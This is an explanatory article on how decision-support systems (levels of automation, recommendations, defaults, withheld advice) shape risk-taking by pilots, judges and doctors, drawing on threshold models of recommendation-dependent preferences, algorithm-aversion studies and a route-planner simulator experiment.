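# Decision support and decision making: how recommendations, option sets, trade-off displays and defaults change the risks people take

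## What it means to support a decision and what it means to make one

Decision support is output from a computer or other system that informs a choice a person still makes. Pilots, judges, doctors and military officers use it. The output can range from information, such as a weather picture, to an instruction, and past a certain point the system is making the choice. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), medicine, economics and law have asked how the form of the support affects the person who receives it, especially whether it leads that person to take a risk or avoid one.

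Suppose a pilot finds a line of thunderstorms across the planned route and has to divert. The pilot can fly through a gap between the storms or take a longer route around them. Flying through the gap is the risky action, because it saves time and fuel if the gap stays open but leaves the pilot worse off than going around if the gap closes. Going around is the safe action, because it avoids that risk in exchange for giving up the possible savings. The pilot is the operator, the person who makes the choice with the system's help.

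That help can take many forms. The most basic is a status display, such as weather radar, which shows where the storms are and leaves the response to the pilot. A forecast adds a prediction, such as a 20% chance that the gap closes before the aircraft reaches it. A constraint-based display marks which actions are feasible or safe without choosing one, such as a map that shades the airspace the aircraft cannot safely enter. The screen may also list three routes, each with its flight time, fuel use and likely turbulence. The three routes are an option set, and the list is also a trade-off display because it shows the figures side by side instead of combining them into one score.

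If the display recommends a single route, it becomes a command display, and the pilot can only accept or refuse. The flight computer may also have the route already loaded and fly it in thirty seconds unless the pilot cancels. The new route is then the default, the option that takes effect if the operator does nothing. Finally, the aircraft may turn without notice, so that the pilot learns of the new route from the compass.

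The radar picture is clearly support and the unannounced turn is clearly a decision, but the forms in between are hard to classify.

### Ten levels and four stages

Early work on automation divided labour between people and machines. In a well-known list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951, people were rated better at improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and machines at fast, repetitive and deductive work. A designer could use the list to give each job to whichever did it better. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, collects the objections: the list is very general, it has no numbers, and people get tired or run short of time, so a job that suits a person in the first hour may not suit them in the ninth. A storm diversion is also not a single job that can be given wholly to a person or a machine.

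A finer scale came out of undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface could control vehicles and mechanical arms that search for and recover objects on the seabed. Divers were nearing their limits at depth, and many of the tasks differed each time, which ruled out fixed automation. The practical course was to let a computer do stretches of the work while a person stayed in charge, and that raised the question of how much to let it do. Their answer had ten levels. Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992, and Inagaki reproduces that version. Paraphrased, with the storm diversion alongside, it runs:

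| Level | What the computer does | In the storm diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The pilot works out a route unaided |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | All flyable routes appear on the screen |
| 3 | Cuts them down to a few | Three routes appear, with their costs |
| 4 | Suggests one | One recommended route appears |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft turns once the pilot presses "accept" |
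| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The loaded route flies unless the pilot cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The aircraft turns and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The pilot has to look up why the heading changed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so determines | A message appears only for turns above some size |
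| 10 | Decides and acts alone | The pilot has no part in it |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes only the default, which is what happens if the pilot does nothing. The route is the same at both levels, the pilot can refuse it, and only one button is needed. A pilot who is busy or undecided stays on the old heading at level 5 but ends up on the new one at level 6.

The scale is poorly suited to distinguishing the milder forms of help. Radar and a forecast offer no alternatives, so strictly they belong at level 1, the same level as no help at all. The shaded map fits only loosely at level 2, since it leaves all the safe routes open without listing any. Because the scale is a single column of numbers, it can also be read as implying that any gain for the computer is a loss for the person, which critics have disputed. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions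 more seriously than anyone expected.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. Radar and forecasts belong to the first two stages, so the framework separates them from systems that select a decision.

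Inagaki's cockpit examples show how much can happen at the early stages. Gathering information includes filtering as well as radar. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell on some aircraft stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to a set height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. The sensors have detected the fire, but the designers have judged that the pilots are better off not hearing about it yet. Analysis includes aids that give no instructions, such as an arc on the navigation display that marks where a descent should begin and a terrain map that colours the ground red, amber or green by its height relative to the aircraft.

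The traffic collision avoidance system selects a decision by detecting another aircraft on a converging path and issuing an advisory such as "climb, climb, climb". Pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. The system occasionally issues unnecessary advisories, and pilots may disregard one they are certain is wrong, so Inagaki puts it at level 4, a single suggestion. He applies the same reasoning to diagnosis. A system that lists several plausible explanations of a fault, each with a degree of belief, is at level 2 or 3, while one that shows only the most likely explanation is at level 4, even though both may use the same calculation.

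Inagaki writes that aviation automates the action stage least, and he is not sure that this is always right. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had responded at once to a ground-proximity warning but did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the crash. Such a mechanism would rank high on the automation scale because it would act without the pilots' approval, but it would still help carry out a decision they had made.

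The stage called "selecting a decision" has two parts, drawing up the options and picking one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with a dynamic control task, treated these as separate functions. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. Evidence from one laboratory task is limited, but it suggests that sharing a job is not always the safe middle course.

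### Why a recommendation is more than a prediction

In the earlier example, the gap has a 20% chance of closing. Suppose the long way round costs an extra $1,000 in fuel and time, and a pilot who finds the gap closed can turn back at a cost of $3,000. The short way through the gap then has an expected cost of 20% of $3,000, or $600, so a system that minimises expected cost would recommend it. If there is no room to turn back, and a closed gap means flying through the edge of a storm, with injuries and damage valued at $50,000, the expected cost of the short way rises to $10,000 and the same system would recommend the long way round.

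The forecast is 20% in both cases, but with these losses the decision threshold falls from one in three to one in fifty. The threshold is the probability of a bad outcome above which the operator should choose the safe action. A prediction is only an estimate of what will happen. A recommendation states which action to take, so it also requires a judgment about how bad each possible loss would be. An operator who reads "take the northern route" cannot see what anyone assumed about the price of fuel or the severity of a broken arm.

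Economists often use "risk" when the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are not. The pilot faces some of both, because the 20% comes from a model that may be inaccurate, and any error in the model also affects a recommendation based on it. In ordinary speech, flying at the gap counts as taking a risk in either case.

The distinction between prediction and recommendation also matters outside aviation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the economist Alex Albright sorts decisions in courts, banks and hospitals into four settings: people get no information from an algorithm, they get its predictions, they get both predictions and recommendations, or rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome. In Albright's analysis, a recommendation supplies a "normative mapping from prediction to action". For example, a bank's model may estimate how likely an applicant is to default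 on a loan, but the bank needs a separate policy to recommend refusal above a certain likelihood, and an employee often still makes the final decision.

A recommendation may reflect a different judgment from the operator's about how bad each outcome would be. A judge deciding on bail weighs the chance that a defendant will commit a crime or miss the court date against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. McKay notes that a defendant can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. A legislature worried about the expense of full jails may weigh these things differently from a judge worried about bad press, so the two can accept the same 20% estimate of risk and still disagree about whether to jail the defendant.

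### Where support ends

A system can do more than support a decision even when a person makes the final choice, because much of the choosing can happen earlier. If the person who programs a pilot's screen leaves out the risky route through the gap, the pilot chooses freely among three long detours and never takes the risk. If the screen lists the gap first, in green, more pilots may take it. A default decides the route for any pilot who does not act.

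Presenting a prediction also involves choices made before the decision maker sees it. In Kentucky, judges who received a risk assessment saw whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, but not the score behind the label. Someone had to choose where moderate ended, so two defendants one point apart could look quite different to the judge. The silent fire bell is a stronger case, because the designers chose which facts the pilot hears and when.

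A system can narrow the options and still only support the decision. Some narrowing is necessary, because a screen showing every flyable route would meet the definition of level 2 but be useless in a storm. A more practical test is whether the operator could find and take an action that the system did not suggest. A pilot who has the radar picture as well as three suggested routes can spot a gap that none of them uses, while a pilot who has only the routes cannot. The same option set therefore counts as support in the first cockpit and comes close to making the decision in the second. The law needs its own line between the two, because responsibility can depend on it, and that line may fall in a different place.

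### Automation bias

An operator who departs from a recommendation overrides it, but the freedom to override does little good if the operator has stopped looking. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, as when a pilot takes the recommended northern route even though the radar shows a storm on it. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a new storm builds but no warning sounds, and the pilot does not look because he has come to rely on the warning.

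Whether an operator shows the bias depends on whether they checked the advice, which is harder to observe than whether they followed it. A pilot who compares the recommendation with the radar and agrees has done the job, even if both turn out to be wrong. Overriding advice is not in itself a sign of good judgment, since people also reject advice that was right. Checking also takes time, and a collision advisory with five seconds to respond leaves very little. A pilot who stops to verify a correct advisory may be worse off than one who obeys it.

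The type of support affects which errors people can make. Errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, occur mainly with recommendations and command displays, although a wrong diagnosis on a status display can mislead people in much the same way. Errors of omission, in which people miss a problem the system didn't flag, can occur with any system that people trust to alert them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

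In a simulator, a researcher can decide who gets which form of help, plant a bad route in the planning tool, and count how many pilots take it. No other method shows cause and effect as clearly, or lets anyone say with confidence which choice was wrong. But the results may not carry over to working cockpits and control rooms. In a reply to Kaber's comments on the evidence behind models of levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that research should move away from constrained, artificial situations and toward the problems that designers of real operating environments face. They also accept that the existing models may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems. Experiments on how to display risks and trade-offs have a similar limit when the choices are hypothetical, because a person who picks a treatment on a questionnaire does not have to live with the consequences.

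In hospital trials, researchers can randomise a default and record what doctors order for real patients. These trials measure the size of the effect well but are less good at explaining it, because a doctor who leaves a preset order alone may agree with it, be in a hurry, or not have noticed it.

Courts rarely randomise, but a change in the law can sometimes partly substitute for randomisation. Kentucky had used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976. In June 2011 its legislature added a recommendation that judges set no money bail, the sum a defendant must pay to go home before trial, for anyone at low or moderate risk. Predictions and recommendations usually arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but in Kentucky the recommendation came later, so decisions before and after it can be compared. This comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else changed at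 the same time. McKay describes another problem, which is that court records reveal a mistake when a released defendant fails to appear, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. Researchers can therefore use the records to show that judges became more lenient much more easily than to show that they became more accurate.

Studies of blame usually describe an accident or a bad verdict and ask people who was at fault. They measure what observers think, but don't show whether a doctor or a pilot foresees that blame and acts on it. Accident reports, by contrast, record minute by minute what experienced people did under real pressure. But investigators write them only when something has gone wrong, so the reports mostly leave out the advisories that pilots followed to safety and the bad ones they ignored.

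## How a recommendation can change a choice

A pilot checks the weather radar and plans to fly through a gap between storms. The flight computer then recommends a longer route around them, and the pilot takes it. The pilot may have concluded that the gap is probably more likely to close than it looked, because the computer has data that the radar lacks. Or the pilot may think the gap is as safe as before, but dread having to explain, if it closes, why the aircraft was there against advice. Or the pilot may have stopped studying the radar once a route appeared on the screen, and so missed a wider gap to the north.

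A recommendation can change what the operator believes about the risk, the consequences the operator will face for an error, or which options the operator looks at. An observer sees the same turn in each case, but the remedies differ. A more accurate forecast does little for a pilot who fears the inquiry, and neither a better forecast nor a more lenient inquiry would help a pilot who never saw the other gap.

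Of these, the penalty for an error is the least obvious and has the most developed theory. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model an operator who chooses between a safe and a risky action after receiving advice. In their model, an operator has recommendation-dependent preferences if the penalty for an error is larger when the error went against a recommendation.

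### The threshold without advice

Suppose p is the probability of a bad outcome. If the operator takes the safe action when the risky one would have succeeded, the loss is c_I. If the operator takes the risky action and it fails, the loss is c_II. Both losses are measured relative to the better action in that situation, so a correct choice has zero loss.

The risky action has an expected cost of p × c_II, and the safe action has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Taking the risk is right as long as p × c_II is no larger than (1 − p) × c_I, which rearranges to:

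p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

In the first storm example, c_I is $1,000 and c_II is $2,000, which is how much more it costs to turn back than to go the long way round. Together, these values give the one-in-three threshold.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c_I to c_II. Suppose from here on that c_I is 1 and c_II is 4. A judge could have these values if they think that releasing a defendant who then commits a crime is four times as bad as jailing one who would not have committed a crime. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%.

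### The threshold after advice

McLaughlin and Spiess add two penalties. D_II is the operator's extra loss from taking a risk that goes wrong after a "safe" recommendation. D_I is the extra loss from playing safe needlessly after a "risky" recommendation. Neither penalty applies if the operator follows the advice, or ignores it and turns out to be right. If D_I is 1 and D_II is 4, every error made against advice brings the operator twice the loss it otherwise would.

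| | No advice | After "safe" | After "risky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of needless caution | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of a risk that goes wrong | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Threshold | 1/5 = 20% | 1/9 = 11% | 2/6 = 33% |

Each threshold is still the value of p at which the two actions have the same expected cost. After a "safe" recommendation, the expected cost of the risky action rises to p × (c_II + D_II), so the threshold falls to c_I / (c_I + c_II + D_II). After a "risky" recommendation, the expected cost of the safe action rises to (1 − p) × (c_I + D_I), so the threshold rises to (c_I + D_I) / (c_I + c_II + D_I).

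A defendant might have a 15% probability of reoffending, given all the information available to the judge, including whatever the recommendation revealed. Release has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4, or 0.60, and jail has an expected loss of 0.85, so release is the right choice. A judge who received a "release" recommendation will release the defendant. A judge who received a "jail" recommendation counts a failed release as 8 instead of 4, which raises the expected loss from release to 1.20, and so jails the same defendant.

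At 25% risk, the expected loss is 1.00 for release and 0.75 for jail, so jail is the right choice. A judge who gets a "jail" recommendation chooses jail. A judge who gets a "release" recommendation counts needless jail as 2, which raises the expected loss for jail to 1.50, so the judge makes the opposite error and releases the defendant.

For any probability between 11% and 33%, the judge follows the recommendation without misjudging the risk. In this model, whether a recommendation makes people more cautious or bolder depends on which action the system recommends.

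### Where the extra cost comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such penalties. One is institutional. A doctor who faces a malpractice suit has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, which is harder after ignoring an algorithm. A manager who hired a poor worker has an easier time explaining it if the pre-employment test was favourable. (Whether observers really do blame people more for departing from advice is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on who is judging.)

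Institutions probably penalize one kind of error much more than the other. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but rarely leads to a lawsuit, and nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. This suggests a large D_II and a D_I close to zero. With D_II at 4 and D_I at zero, the threshold still falls to 11% after "safe" advice but stays at 20% after "risky" advice.

The other reason is psychological. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the reference point is the result of following the recommendation, much as a default might set one. If losses count double, a judge who releases a defendant against advice and sees them reoffend loses 4 compared with following the advice, but feels it as 8. A judge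 who jails a defendant needlessly against advice loses 1 and feels it as 2. If losses count λ times as much as gains, D_I equals (λ − 1) × c_I and D_II equals (λ − 1) × c_II, so a λ of 2 produces the penalties of 1 and 4 above.

These explanations predict different behaviour after advice to take a risk. Someone who fears only an inquiry would treat a "risky" recommendation only as information, while someone with loss aversion would take risks that they would otherwise refuse. Legal protection for doctors who override an algorithm would reduce the fear of a lawsuit but would not change loss aversion. McLaughlin and Spiess do not estimate the size of either penalty. The field evidence they consider related includes Albright's finding that recommendations changed how Kentucky judges weighed risks.

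### What over-adherence costs

A judge hears the defendant answer questions, and a pilot sees the cloud ahead. This private information, which the system usually lacks, is a large part of the reason for keeping a person in the decision. As the penalties for departing from advice grow, the operator does so only when nearly certain the advice is wrong, so what the operator knows affects fewer decisions.

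An example from the paper shows how much this can matter. The operator and the system each have a number between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and the two numbers are independent. The outcome is bad if they add up to 1 or more. The system recommends "risky" if its own number is at most one half, and "safe" otherwise. With error costs of 1 and 4, the average loss per decision is as follows, counting only the real costs and not the penalties that the operator feels.

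| What the operator receives | No penalties | D_I = 1, D_II = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 0.20 | 0.216 |
| "Safe", "don't know" or "risky", each a third of the time | 0.133 | 0.140 |

An operator without advice takes the risk when their own number is at most 0.2. With advice and no penalties, that cut-off becomes 0.6 when the recommendation is "risky" and 0.1 when it is "safe", and the loss halves. The penalties move the cut-offs further apart, to 0.67 and 0.06, and add about 8% to the loss. With these numbers, over-adherence is a modest problem, and the advice is still well worth having.

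If the penalties are so large that the operator never departs from the advice, the loss rises to 0.625, which is worse than the 0.40 of an operator with no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that in some settings, every possible way of giving recommendations does worse than giving none. This happens when the penalties are very high and the system knows much less than the operator. It cannot happen without penalties if the operator interprets the advice correctly, because extra information then never hurts.

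The penalties distort decisions most in hard cases. An operator who is sure what will happen doesn't expect to be wrong and so ignores them, but one who is likely to be wrong either way has a strong reason to agree with the system.

### Giving less advice

A designer who expects over-adherence can change the conditions under which the system gives each recommendation. The best rule for advising can differ from the best rule for deciding alone. In the two-number example, a system deciding alone would take the risk only when its number was at most 0.2, while the best cut-off for a system that advises is 0.5. The adviser can recommend the risk more often because the operator will catch many of the bad cases.

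Penalties move the best cut-off again. If operators are too reluctant to override "safe", the system should recommend "safe" less often, so that the distortion affects fewer decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this only for small penalties and under some regularity conditions, and they note exceptions. In the example, with D_II at 4 and D_I at zero, the best cut-off moves only from 0.50 to about 0.51, and the saving is negligible.

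Adding a "don't know" response reduces the loss much more. If the system makes a recommendation only when its number is in the top or bottom third, the loss in the example falls from 0.216 to 0.140. Most of this improvement comes from having three possible messages, which carry more information than two. Even for an operator who feels no penalties, the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.133. The rest of the improvement comes from the assumption that operators feel no penalty for a mistake made after "don't know".

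The argument for silence is more surprising when the system gives a probability instead of a recommendation. A doctor may read a high risk score as an implied instruction to order a test. Suppose each kind of error carries a loss of 1, so the right threshold is 50%, and taking a risk against a score above 50% adds a penalty of 2 if it ends badly. The operator's own evidence can move the probability up or down by about 25 points. At a score of 49%, the operator correctly takes the risk in about half of cases. At 51%, the operator never takes it, because the penalty lowers the threshold to 25% and even the most reassuring evidence leaves the probability at 26%.

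Withholding scores close to 50% removes this jump. The operator loses a little information, since 49% and 51% now look the same, but goes back to using their own evidence. For an operator who faces no penalties, withholding these scores would only do harm. An operator may also read meaning into a missing score, particularly if the system tends to withhold scores for a certain type of patient.

The model also implies that adding an explicit recommendation is a mistake if the operator can already see the probability. The recommendation adds no information about the outcome, so it can only distort the choice. This conclusion assumes that the operator and the designer agree about how bad each error is.

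### A test with hiring decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024, revised 2026) tested several ways of giving and withholding advice in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Online, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. The algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Perfect use of either piece of information alone would make 76% of decisions correct. Participants earned a $2 bonus if one randomly picked decision was correct.

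| Advice | Correct decisions | Applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Predictive: the algorithm's own best decision | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| Predictive, with no advice on types B and C | 78.8% | 65.9% |
| Complementary: the best decision for sales and communications only | 81.6% | 66.9% |
| Complementary, with no advice on types B and C | 80.1% | 60.9% |

The predictive and complementary algorithms disagreed about one personality type. Type E applicants were good on the whole, but only because of the engineers among them, and participants already knew to hire engineers. The complementary algorithm therefore advised against hiring type E. This was worse advice for anyone who followed it blindly, but participants who received it did better than either a person or an algorithm could alone. An adviser's accuracy matters much more in cases where its advice changes the decision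 than in cases where it doesn't.

Withholding advice had mixed results. It improved on the predictive algorithm by 2.6 percentage points. Adding it to the complementary algorithm did not help, though the small drop could have been due to chance. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with that combination, making one mistake in 25 decisions, but McLaughlin and Spiess think it may have been too complicated for real participants. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 wrongly answered at least one question about how their algorithm worked. Noti and Chen (2023), whom they cite, found more encouraging results. People relied more on advice when the system sometimes withheld it, and selective withholding could improve their accuracy.

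The design of the advice changed how often participants took the risky action, which was hiring. In the same task with the same applicants, participants hired 75.3% of applicants when they received predictive advice and 60.9% when they used the complementary algorithm, which gave no advice on types B and C.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about the penalties themselves. The two kinds of error had the same consequences for participants, nobody was held accountable for ignoring advice, and participants never learned whether they had been right. They went against 20% to 28% of recommendations, often correctly, as when they hired engineers against advice. This supports the idea that a designer should plan for how people respond, but it doesn't show that people respond as the threshold formulas predict.

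The 2024 paper also gives a rule for designers who know how people decide without help. If a risk that goes wrong is four times as bad as needless caution, the system should advise caution in a type of case when at least 20% of the risks people take unaided go wrong. It should advise taking the risk when at least 80% of their unaided cautious choices are needless, and otherwise give no advice. The rule assumes that people are at least as likely to follow advice when they were about to make a mistake as when they were about to be right. If they mostly follow it when they were about to be right, the system should give advice less often.

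### Where the model stops

The threshold formulas cover a choice between two actions that the operator can see, so they don't apply to a pilot who stops looking for other routes. McLaughlin and Spiess mention experiments by Green and Chen (2019) and Fogliato and colleagues (2022), which found that people followed advice more closely if they saw it at the start than if they first made a provisional judgment. Recommendation-dependent preferences alone would not produce this result, since the penalty for an error against advice is the same either way. The result fits better with the idea that early advice directs what people look at or anchors their estimate.

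Banker and Khetani (2019) found that algorithmic advice could lead people to choose options that were plainly worse than others available. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, nobody does this knowingly, because the penalties apply only to errors and a person who is certain of the right answer expects no penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a variant with a flat penalty for any departure from advice, right or wrong, such as the paperwork a hospital requires for an override. If the flat penalty for ignoring "safe" advice exceeds c_I, the operator never takes the risk, even when it is sure to pay off.

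The model also assumes that operators know how the system produces its recommendations and can work out what each one implies, which may not be true of a real pilot. If the system recommends the detour whenever the risk exceeds 20%, but the pilot thinks it does so only above 50%, the pilot will be more alarmed than the evidence warrants. This is an error of belief and would occur even without penalties.

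The case against over-adherence depends on the operator weighing the possible errors correctly to begin with. Take a judge who fears bad press and privately treats a failed release as nine times as bad as needless jail, although the legislature's ratio is four. Without advice, this judge releases defendants only up to a 10% risk. A "release" recommendation with a penalty D_I of 1.25 would raise the threshold to the 20% that the legislature wants. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that recommendation dependence can improve decisions in such cases. Whether the change is an improvement more broadly depends on whose weighting of the errors should prevail.

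### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In the model the penalties are never negative, so advice can only pull people towards the recommended option. Some people, however, seem to react against advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of an algorithm or a person. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

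A small change to the threshold can account for such people. Suppose that being misled by a machine feels worse than making one's own mistake, so that needless caution counts as a loss of 2 instead of 1 when it came from following "safe" advice. The threshold after that advice rises to 2/6, or 33%. If the advice has not changed the operator's estimate of the risk, the operator now takes risks that they would have refused without advice. A system that recommends caution too often could have this effect on the people it is meant to restrain.

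Across six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about an image and predicting how popular songs would be and whom people would find attractive.

The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than the names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm err, but Logg and colleagues point out that others have often cited the work as if it were about how much people use algorithms in general. Algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and an outside adviser's. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts regularly. They relied less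 on the advice than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues report that this made them less accurate.

Pilots, judges and doctors resemble the professionals more than the lay people because they have expertise, compare the advice with their own judgment, and will see the system make mistakes over a career. This is a reason to expect them to follow the advice less than a typical online participant would. But they are also the people most exposed to lawsuits and inquiries, which is a reason to expect them to follow it more. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

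More recent work also finds no single general attitude towards algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about equally when they choose between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, while many others did not move. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews earlier studies and concludes that aversion to algorithms and preference for them both depend on context, and that aversion is often stronger among experts.

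People can be willing to use an algorithm and still reject much of its advice. In the pricing experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a substantial share of participants adopted the algorithm but frequently overrode it, especially when it recommended punishing a competitor. The paper suggests that participants may have lost trust in the algorithm when its advice looked unprofitable, much as people do when they see an algorithm make an error. A simpler explanation is that punishing a competitor usually means giving up profit now for the sake of later rounds, and people may be reluctant to do that whoever suggests it.

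People may be more willing to use a system if they can override it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and found that people would use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. If a designer makes overrides difficult so that operators don't discard good advice, fewer operators may choose to use the system.

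## Simulator experiments on advice, status information and open choice

In a simulator, researchers can give pilots different kinds of help with the same storm and decide in advance when the help will be wrong. They have run such experiments on airline routes, icing and helicopter navigation. Good advice usually improved decisions, and bad advice left people worse off than no advice did. The results are less consistent on whether information without a recommendation is safer.

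### Thirty airline pilots and a route planner

Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested a computer route planner on 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying (*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*). Each pilot had to reroute a simulated flight because of storms. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) published the experiment as a journal article, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*.

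All the pilots could see the same maps of storms, winds and airways, and the planner calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route they proposed. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the planner. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points. In the constraints version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version kept all these tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as the pilot opened the case. The suggested route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain, and pilots could reject it.

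The pilots planned four flights in the same order and talked aloud as they worked. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group did each thing.

| Flight | What the pilots did | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Chicago area | Examined more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Chicago area | Examined more than one kind of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
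| | Chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Examined more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| | Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Examined more than one kind of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| | Chose the northern route that the planner suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's suggestions helped most on the Oakland flight. A solid line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and the detours to the north and south were about equally long, but the southern one had headwinds, so it took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the southern detour, and three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. Seven of the ten pilots in the constraints group didn't open it either, but nine went north because the computer found that route for them.

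This was partly luck, because the planner searched for the shortest route within the pilot's limits, not the one with the best winds. If the winds had been reversed, it would probably have suggested the slower route, and the pilots who skipped the wind map would have had no way to know.

The effect was different on the Portland flight, where a line of storms lay across the planned route and the one gap in it was expected to close. The planner suggested passing to the north and then turning south close to the edge of the forecast storm. Only two sketching pilots chose this route, while six went further north before turning. Smith and colleagues consider both choices reasonable. The suggested route saved fuel, and the wider detour left more room in case the storm moved further than expected. Sketching also had a drawback, since two pilots in that group wasted fuel by leaving the original route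 later than they should have.

### When the suggestion was poor

On the flight to San Antonio, storms were scattered over a large area, and some reached 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000. The planner automatically suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, so the gap might have closed before the aircraft got there. The planner did not allow for this because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the planner suggested a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

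Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and one in the sketching group. The experiment's best-known claim, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", is based on these counts.

The claim rests on a difference of four pilots to one. Smith and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and an exact test on the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.30, so a difference this large would be unsurprising even if the design had no effect. The researchers also had only their own judgment that the eastern route was poor, because nobody could fly it to see whether the storms closed in. However, two pilots who had chosen it, one from the sketching group and one from the automatic group, said afterwards that they preferred the western route.

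The New Orleans flight is the closest of the four to a plain choice between a risky and a safe action. A single storm near Dallas was drifting slowly north. The planner suggested the shorter route, which passed north of the storm. The southern route was safer but used about 2% more fuel. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Smith and colleagues see no objective way to say which pilots were right, because the pilots may have valued fuel and safety differently.

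On all three of these flights, the planner suggested a route that passed closer to the storms than the one more cautious pilots preferred. It minimised distance and put no value on a margin for error, so any influence it had on pilots was towards greater risk. A planner that required a wide margin would presumably have had the opposite effect. As in the threshold model, whether advice increases or reduces risk-taking depends on what the system recommends.

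### Why a ready-made plan changed the decision

Smith and colleagues reject "overreliance", the idea that the pilots trusted the computer and stopped looking, because it doesn't fit the San Antonio flight. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group examined more than one kind of route on that flight, the most of any group. Overreliance does fit the Portland flight, where none of the 20 pilots in the constraints and automatic groups examined routes on both sides of the storm. Smith and colleagues use the think-aloud records to trace how the suggestion affected each step of the decision.

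One pilot in the automatic group began the San Antonio flight by comparing the suggested eastern route with the original plan, before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and went back to the eastern one. Several other pilots did much the same.

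This comparison was uneven. The pilots checked the western route for forecast turbulence, a test the eastern route was bound to pass because the planner had designed it to avoid forecast turbulence. The eastern route's weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and these pilots showed no sign of having considered that. Ruling out the western route left them with the eastern one, which the planner had suggested.

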